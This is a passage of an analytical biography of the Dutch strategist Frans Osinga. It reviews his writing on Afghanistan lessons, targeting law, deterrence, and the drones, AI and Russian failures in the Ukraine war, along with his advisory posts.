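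Civilians became more important in the task force after that. The reconstruction team had started with two civilian officials and ended with thirteen, and from March 2009 a diplomat led it and shared command of the whole task force. Large operations also changed. In the early ones, troops had swept a valley and left, the insurgents had come straight back, and the inhabitants had blamed ISAF for the fighting. For Operation Tura Ghar in January 2009, the Dutch first quietly contacted tribal leaders, then put a patrol base in the middle of the valley.

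The chapter credits much of this shift to a better understanding of the population. But it also reports that enough Afghan soldiers and police to hold cleared ground had become available only shortly before. A force that can't stay in a valley has to leave after clearing it, however well its officers know the tribes, so some of the shift may have come from extra manpower rather than learning. The chapter acknowledges that Afghan troops were pivotal but doesn't try to separate the two causes.

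They are convincing on what happened to the lessons afterwards. Early in the mission, officers from the first rotations wrote a 33-page paper urging the army to concentrate on the population instead of the enemy. The armed forces never officially distributed it, for no obvious reason. The officers turned it into two articles for *Militaire Spectator*, but the army's next doctrine scarcely mentioned counterinsurgency. Commanders passed on what they had learned mostly to successors they knew personally. This improved training between rotations, but methods such as meetings with local leaders still varied widely from one to the next.

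De Wijk and Osinga had given part of the explanation in their 2010 chapter. The ministry had a central department for evaluations, but it neglected operational lessons, which had always been left to the separate services. New budget cuts were now threatening the first attempts to fix this. In *Strategic underperformance* (2021), Osinga extended the point to Western forces in general, arguing that frequent changes of defence policy and falling budgets hamper learning. He also supervised a Leiden dissertation on the problem, *The Crucible of War* (2023), in which van der Vorm studied Dutch and British learning during and after the campaigns in southern Afghanistan.

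### Choosing targets and attacking them lawfully

Osinga's 2010 chapter had described the American argument over what to bomb and for what purpose. *Targeting: The Challenges of Modern Warfare* is about how armed forces make such choices and how law and ethics limit them. He edited it with two specialists in law: Paul Ducheine, a Dutch brigadier general and professor at the Defence Academy, and Michael Schmitt, who directed a centre for international law at the US Naval War College. The book appeared in November 2015 with a 2016 copyright date, so lists give both years.

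Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may aim at fighters and at military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge that carries ammunition to the front would normally qualify, but probably not after the army using it has surrendered. The attacker must call off a strike even on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. He must also take feasible precautions, such as confirming what the target is or hitting the bridge when it is likely to be empty.

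Ducheine, Schmitt and Osinga (2015) combined this with history and operational practice in *Targeting*, a handbook for officers, government lawyers and academics. The book begins with the evolution of targeting and the current process, then covers legal and ethical constraints. The last part takes up newer issues: autonomous weapons, coalition operations, the killing of terrorist leaders, and non-kinetic targeting. *Non-kinetic capabilities* (2016) defines targeting broadly, as using military means to influence "a target (or addressee)" for a political or military goal. This definition covers messages meant to persuade enemy soldiers to desert as well as bombing.

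Osinga's own contribution, written with Mark Roorda, was *From Douhet to drones, air warfare, and the evolution of targeting* (2016). Giulio Douhet was an Italian theorist of bombing between the world wars. The chapter uses the history of air warfare to identify what has shaped the choice of targets, including technology, the political objective and competition between the armed services for money. The last factor is a useful addition because an air force that wants new bombers has a reason to prefer strategies that require them, even if other targets would be better.

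He had already written with Ducheine about drones, one of the more contested subjects in this field. In March 2013 they published an opinion article in *NRC Handelsblad* under a headline to the effect that drones can indeed be useful, and Osinga published a longer chapter on the drone debate the same year. The University of Exeter announced the 2015 volume, *Targeting*, as the first multidisciplinary treatment of its subject. Schmitt was also a professor there, so the university was promoting its own author's work.

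### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Osinga worked with Tim Sweijs of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, on the 2020 volume of NL ARMS, the yearly review of the Faculty of Military Sciences. In 2019 the two had written a chapter on NATO's technological edge. Sweijs was also interested in defence planning, and in *Playing Your Strengths* he and Bekkers complained that most Western states were planning future forces that closely resembled their current ones.

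*Deterrence in the 21st Century* came out in February 2021 and is free to read online. Leiden University describes it as a standard textbook. The editors wrote the preface together, and Sweijs and Osinga (2021) closed the volume with *Conclusion*, a 28-page chapter on insights from theory and practice.

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, and its two main methods are punishment and denial. Punishment makes reaching a goal more damaging for the opponent, while denial takes away the means of reaching it, which makes success less likely. Osinga had defined both in his chapter on transformation, when discussing how to coerce an opponent who has already acted.

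Suppose a government values a neighbour's province at 100, gives an invasion a 60 per cent chance of success and expects losses of 40 whether or not it succeeds. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20, so it invades. If the neighbour builds defences that reduce the chance of success to 30 per cent, the government expects a net loss of 10, and the neighbour has denied it a reason to attack. The neighbour could instead leave its defences as they are and threaten retaliation that would inflict a further loss of 50. If the government fully believes the threat, it expects a net loss of 30 and does not invade. But if it thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the neighbour will retaliate, it expects a punishment of about 17 and still invades, because that leaves an expected gain of about 3.

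Punishment can therefore be cheaper than denial, but it fails if the opponent doubts the threat. Such doubt was a central worry of the Cold War, when carrying out a nuclear threat could have meant national suicide. Denial relies more on forces that the opponent can see, though he may still misjudge how well they will fight.

The sums also assume that leaders calculate. Osinga discussed this weakness in his inaugural lecture, a little over a year before the volume came out. He described the years from 1950 to 1970 as the golden age of strategic studies, when scholars from several disciplines developed theories of deterrence and ladders of nuclear escalation. Critics later objected that game theory and cold rationality had pushed out the human side, and that the vocabulary made politics sound clearer than it was. Osinga found the criticism understandable and thought the field's narrow focus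 on the superpowers, technology and a "bizarrely clinical" deterrence strategy had damaged its scholarly relevance. The end of the Cold War then cast doubt on the importance of ideas such as mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. In 2021 he published an article in *Atlantisch Perspectief* on the "rediscovery and redefinition" of deterrence.

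## Leiden professor, commentator on Ukraine and government adviser, 2019–2026

Osinga became professor by special appointment of War Studies at Leiden on 1 January 2019. The chair, endowed by the KVBK, was at the Institute of Security and Global Affairs in The Hague, and he held it alongside his post in Breda. In 2023 he retired from the Dutch armed forces, which require their personnel to retire early, and became an Officer in the Order of Orange-Nassau with Swords. Leiden made him a full professor the same year.

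In July 2023 Osinga told Leiden University that he wanted to create an entire track on war studies. He said he hardly got round to teaching strategic theory and that Leiden, unlike Breda, had no course on the future of war. Martijn Kitzen, with whom he had written about Uruzgan, has since joined him at the institute. Leiden University's *Martijn Kitzen has been appointed professor by special appointment of Military Science* (2025) dates Kitzen's appointment, also on behalf of the KVBK, from 1 January.

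### The inaugural lecture

Osinga probably gave his inaugural lecture on Monday 11 November 2019, the date announced in Leiden University's *We need to be better prepared for war* (2019). The printed booklet of the lecture gives the date as Monday 11 October, but that day was a Friday.

He argued that Europe had spent thirty years denying that it was at war and had forgotten the lessons of its missions. The Dutch campaign in Uruzgan, whose lessons barely reached army doctrine, fits this description well. A little over two years before Russia invaded Ukraine, he also warned that Europe, though mainly busy with peace operations, had to take the risk of a major war seriously again. He did not try to predict when such a war would start, and in 2020 he published an article expressing reservations about another writer's forecast of war in that year.

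The lecture also covered AI and autonomous weapons, which might speed up escalation, weaken human control and make nuclear forces easier to find. He returned to all of this in "A new military revolution?", a four-part series with Adelbert Bronkhorst, director of science at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. The series fills most of *Jubileumeditie September 2025* by Adang, Bronkhorst and colleagues (2025), a special issue of Militaire Spectator for the KVBK's 160th anniversary.

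### What he reports about AI and what he thinks

Bronkhorst and Osinga mostly report other people's arguments when they describe the debate on AI before 2022. The fear about escalation was that rivals would automate as many decisions as they could, because each worried that a faster opponent would surprise it. A false alarm could then set off a response before anyone had time to check the alarm.

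The nuclear argument concerns weapons that a state hides or moves around so that no attacker can destroy them all. AI could combine data from satellites, aircraft and undersea sensors to find them, and hypersonic missiles could hit them before their owner reacted. A government that feared this might launch at the first warning. Bronkhorst and Osinga also report doubts. If both rivals have hypersonic missiles, neither gains much, and existing ballistic missiles can already overwhelm the defences around land-based launchers.

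They describe a Western consensus that a person should remain involved in choosing targets. Critics doubted that a machine could tell civilians from fighters or judge whether the harm to civilians was proportionate, and they asked who would answer for its mistakes. Supporters replied that an autonomous weapon has no data link for an enemy to jam, and that swarms could overwhelm air defences. Some also asked how different such weapons were from the automatic systems that already shoot down missiles.

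Their own judgements are easier to find in their writing on drones. They think many early objections to armed drones were unjustified and that drones in principle allow closer compliance with the laws of war than crewed aircraft do. They also predict that the military results in Ukraine will outweigh ethical objections for governments and lead them to invest more in drones and autonomous weapons, but this prediction doesn't answer the objections about civilians and responsibility.

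### Why Russia's plan failed

Osinga published steadily on Ukraine from 2023. His 2024 chapter "Putin's War, a European Tragedy" covers why Russia's war failed and what that means for NATO. It is one of the two accounts the series refers readers to for the history of the fighting.

The Kremlin had planned a campaign of about ten days and massed 150,000 to 190,000 troops, with three times as many tanks and artillery pieces as Ukraine and ten times as many combat aircraft. Bronkhorst and Osinga attribute much of the failure to old-fashioned mistakes. Putin believed that Ukraine was divided and its government weak, and did not foresee how quickly the West would respond. The planning was so secret that front-line units received their orders far too late and had barely coordinated with the artillery, the air force or their suppliers. A corrupt and centralised command left little room for initiative.

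They call Russia's failure to win control of the air a strategic blunder. The day before the invasion, Ukraine moved its mobile air defences and fighters away from their known bases, so the first Russian missiles hit largely empty sites. Russian jamming blinded Ukrainian air defences for a while, but it also disrupted Russia's own communications, and Russia stopped it after a few days. The Ukrainian missiles then worked again, and Russia lost an estimated 88 aircraft and helicopters in the first week. Within weeks its pilots were attacking mostly from Russian and Belarusian airspace, and its army advanced largely without air support.

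This affects how much NATO can learn from the trench war that followed. If Russia had controlled the air, it could have bombed infantry positions and the command posts that direct drones and artillery, and tanks might have been able to manoeuvre again. Bronkhorst and Osinga therefore reject the conclusion that heavy losses have made the tank obsolete. The argument is good, but it reassures NATO only if NATO could win control of the air itself. In the second article they describe how Russian air defences, especially in Kaliningrad, had been eroding NATO's advantage in the air since 2014.

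Some of their casualty figures call for caution. They put Russian losses in 2024 at 427,000 soldiers for 4,168 square kilometres, or about 102 per square kilometre, but a page earlier they give an average of ten. Their figures for September and October of that year work out at about 53. All of these numbers, except perhaps the lowest, support the conclusion that Russia took very heavy losses for very little ground.

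Osinga's public commentary became more concerned with the danger to the rest of Europe. An early Leiden University news item about him had the headline "we should have anticipated the invasion". A later one carried the advice that the Netherlands should consider a possible direct confrontation with Russia. In February 2025, the headline was "War with Russia more likely now Trump has spurned Europe". That view fits his earlier writing on Europe's dependence on American forces, since an attacker has less to fear if it doubts that the Americans will defend Europe.

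### Defence planning in smaller countries

The same dependence makes planning difficult for a country like the Netherlands, which cannot buy everything and has to guess which kind of war to prepare for. In 2024 Osinga edited *Defence Planning for Small and Middle Powers* with Tim Sweijs, his co-editor on deterrence, and Saskia van Genugten. The book is about force development, the long process of deciding what an armed force should be able to do, then buying equipment and training people for it.

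Bronkhorst and Osinga draw on the book to explain why new technology has rarely determined European investment or led to a thorough revision of doctrine. Governments spend according to the threats they currently see, and the public may question whether a new weapon is legitimate. A service short of money may resist a technology that threatens its role. A technology that would also require new doctrine and a new organisation is even easier to postpone.

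### A strict test for a revolution

In 2003 Osinga had deliberately avoided the question of whether a revolution in military affairs (RMA) had really occurred. In the 2025 series he and Bronkhorst set a high bar for the term, starting from a definition by Richard Hundley of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Bronkhorst and Osinga require that:

1. warfare changes so much that a dominant force's core strengths become obsolete or new ones appear;
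2. armed forces combine the new technology with new tactics, doctrine, organisation or strategy;
3. the first force to do this gains a considerable advantage over others.

They point out that most technology forecasts ignore the second requirement. A broader "military revolution" also changes how whole societies prepare for war, as industrialisation did.

They think the Gulf War of 1991 meets the test. The political scientist Stephen Biddle had denied this, arguing that ground combat had changed little and that training and tactics mattered more than technology. They answer that he looked at the 100 hours of ground war and ignored the weeks of bombing before it. This is a fair point about the campaign as a whole, but it does not refute Biddle's observation about ground combat.

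The series then compares the forecasts made before 2022 with the war in Ukraine, as Osinga had done more briefly in a 2024 article, "Visions on Future War". Some analysts had expected mostly irregular wars against armed groups. Others expected a long contest of sabotage, disinformation and economic pressure, and the boldest expected the return of large-scale war at a pace set by AI. Large-scale war returned in Ukraine, but much of the fighting has been slow.

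Cyberattacks most clearly fell short of what forecasters had expected. An attack on the satellite provider Viasat an hour before the invasion made military communication with the front almost impossible in the first week. Ukraine recovered by using other systems, including Starlink, and most later attacks had little strategic effect. Missiles and drones did far more damage to the electricity supply than cyberattacks did.

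### Drones and AI at the front

Drones are the strongest evidence for a revolution. Russia and Ukraine probably used more than three million of them in 2024. Small drones carrying a grenade give an infantryman his own precision weapon, and Ukrainian units have found 86 per cent of their targets with drones. Bronkhorst and Osinga explain the effect on the fighting mainly through the time between seeing a target and hitting it, which used to be about thirty minutes. Linking drones to command posts and artillery has cut it to a few minutes, and sometimes to between 30 and 180 seconds.

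A tank that stops for ten minutes is therefore in great danger now, whereas under the old system it was fairly safe. Soldiers survive by dispersing and hiding, but an attacker has to bring troops and vehicles together, which drones are likely to detect. This is why the authors think defence has become stronger than attack. The idea is also familiar from Osinga's articles on network-centric warfare, but the equipment is now much cheaper and both sides use it.

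Drones also have clear limits. Each lasts five or six missions on average, and only about 30 per cent of drone attacks reach their target. Jamming accounts for many of the losses. When Ukraine was jamming signals around 900 MHz, Russia brought in drones that used frequencies from 700 to 1,000 MHz, and the Ukrainian equipment immediately became useless against them. A countermeasure to a new device sometimes appears within a few weeks. One recent solution to jamming is to steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam.

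Cheap weapons have a different advantage in the struggle over Ukrainian cities. In fourteen large Russian attacks, Ukraine shot down on average 92 per cent of the Shahed drones and 77 per cent of the cruise missiles. At those rates, an attack with 90 drones and 100 cruise missiles would get about seven drones and 23 missiles through. Russia can gain even from the drones that don't get through, because Ukraine would have to deal with all 190 weapons, and the missiles it fires are expensive and hard to replace.

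Ukraine attacked the Russian Black Sea Fleet with missiles, aerial drones and uncrewed boats costing about 60,000 euros. According to the third article, these attacks sank or badly damaged about 30 per cent of the fleet, a more cautious figure than the half given at the start of the series. The rest of the fleet withdrew to a base 320 kilometres further east.

The evidence on AI is more limited. Software from the American company Palantir combines satellite images, drone footage, social media and intelligence reports to find targets and follow Russian units. Other programs analyse unencrypted radio traffic, locate minefields or let drones navigate without GPS. Soldiers still make the tactical decisions about using units and weapons. Bronkhorst and Osinga add that drones can reportedly now find, follow and destroy a target without an operator, and that one person can control several drones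 as a swarm.

They credit AI with saving personnel, time and lives, but give no figures separating its contribution from that of the drones and data links. In a footnote they describe the literature on the subject as extensive and rather repetitive. Much of what they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, so their account describes an early stage.

### An "embryonic" revolution

Bronkhorst and Osinga conclude the third article by saying that an AI revolution seems near or is even a fact. Early in the fourth, they accept that Ukraine shows an RMA, mainly in land warfare, because a combination of technologies has made older tactics obsolete and defence dominant. A few pages later, under the heading "An embryonic RMA", they warn against hype and doubt whether an AI revolution has happened yet.

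These statements are partly compatible, since drones can change ground combat without AI being the main cause. But the authors often use the two labels interchangeably, and their test supports the cautious version more. The first requirement is largely met. On the second, they acknowledge that both armies are still experimenting and that neither has settled on a new doctrine or organisation. The third is the most doubtful, because an opponent can quickly copy or counter technology that is cheap and commercially available. They conclude that it will be difficult for anyone to turn this revolution into a lasting lead.

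They also doubt that the technologies are mature. Hypersonic missiles have made little difference, AI mainly helps at the tactical level, and nobody has used autonomous weapons on the scale the forecasters imagined. Training, logistics, morale and minefields still matter a great deal, and one war between two armies with mostly twentieth-century equipment is a narrow basis for general claims. Robert Adang, the KVBK's chairman, makes a similar point in his foreword by quoting a naval captain who told the association in 1946 that, throughout history, new weapons had only added to the total and had never made another disappear completely.

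### What Europe should do

Bronkhorst and Osinga judge these lessons for Europe by whether they help deter Russia. At its Madrid summit in June 2022, NATO moved from deterrence by punishment to deterrence by denial. Under the older approach, Russia might have quickly seized part of a Baltic state and waited to see whether the allies would fight to get it back. Denial requires enough troops, ammunition and air defence near the border to convince Moscow that even a small, fast attack would fail.

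They think the new technology can strengthen this strategy. That is plausible, because NATO would be the defender, and drones and mines inflict heavy losses on an attacker that gathers its forces. The same technology also threatens NATO's own troops. They expect armed forces to need heavy investment in jammers, guns and lasers against drones, and large stocks of air-defence missiles. European governments discovered how small their stocks were when they tried to make up for the interruption in American aid to Ukraine from October 2023.

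Their advice goes beyond new equipment. They recommend Russia's failure in 2022 to NATO units as a reminder of what happens to a force that cannot coordinate its army, air force and logistics. The pace of adaptation is harder for ministries to deal with. If a government buys a huge stock of one type of drone, the enemy may be able to jam it before the last one arrives, so the ability to keep changing the design is probably as valuable as the stock.

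### Advisory work and current posts

Osinga advises on some of these questions officially. According to Leiden University, he is a member of the AIV and of its Committee on Peace and Security. He is listed as a co-author of its 2024 reports on Ukraine and on hybrid threats, and of a 2025 report on safety and security in space. Each report has a dozen or more authors, so they are a poor guide to his personal opinions.

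He also sits on the Strategic Advisory Board of TNO Defence, part of the organisation where Bronkhorst works. He remains Professor of War Studies at Leiden, which lists deterrence, military adaptation and the strategic implications of AI among his research subjects. His other publications from 2025 include the chapter on air power in *The Cambridge History of Strategy*. A more recent Leiden news item about him, marking four years of war in Ukraine, is about what Europe can learn from the battlefield.
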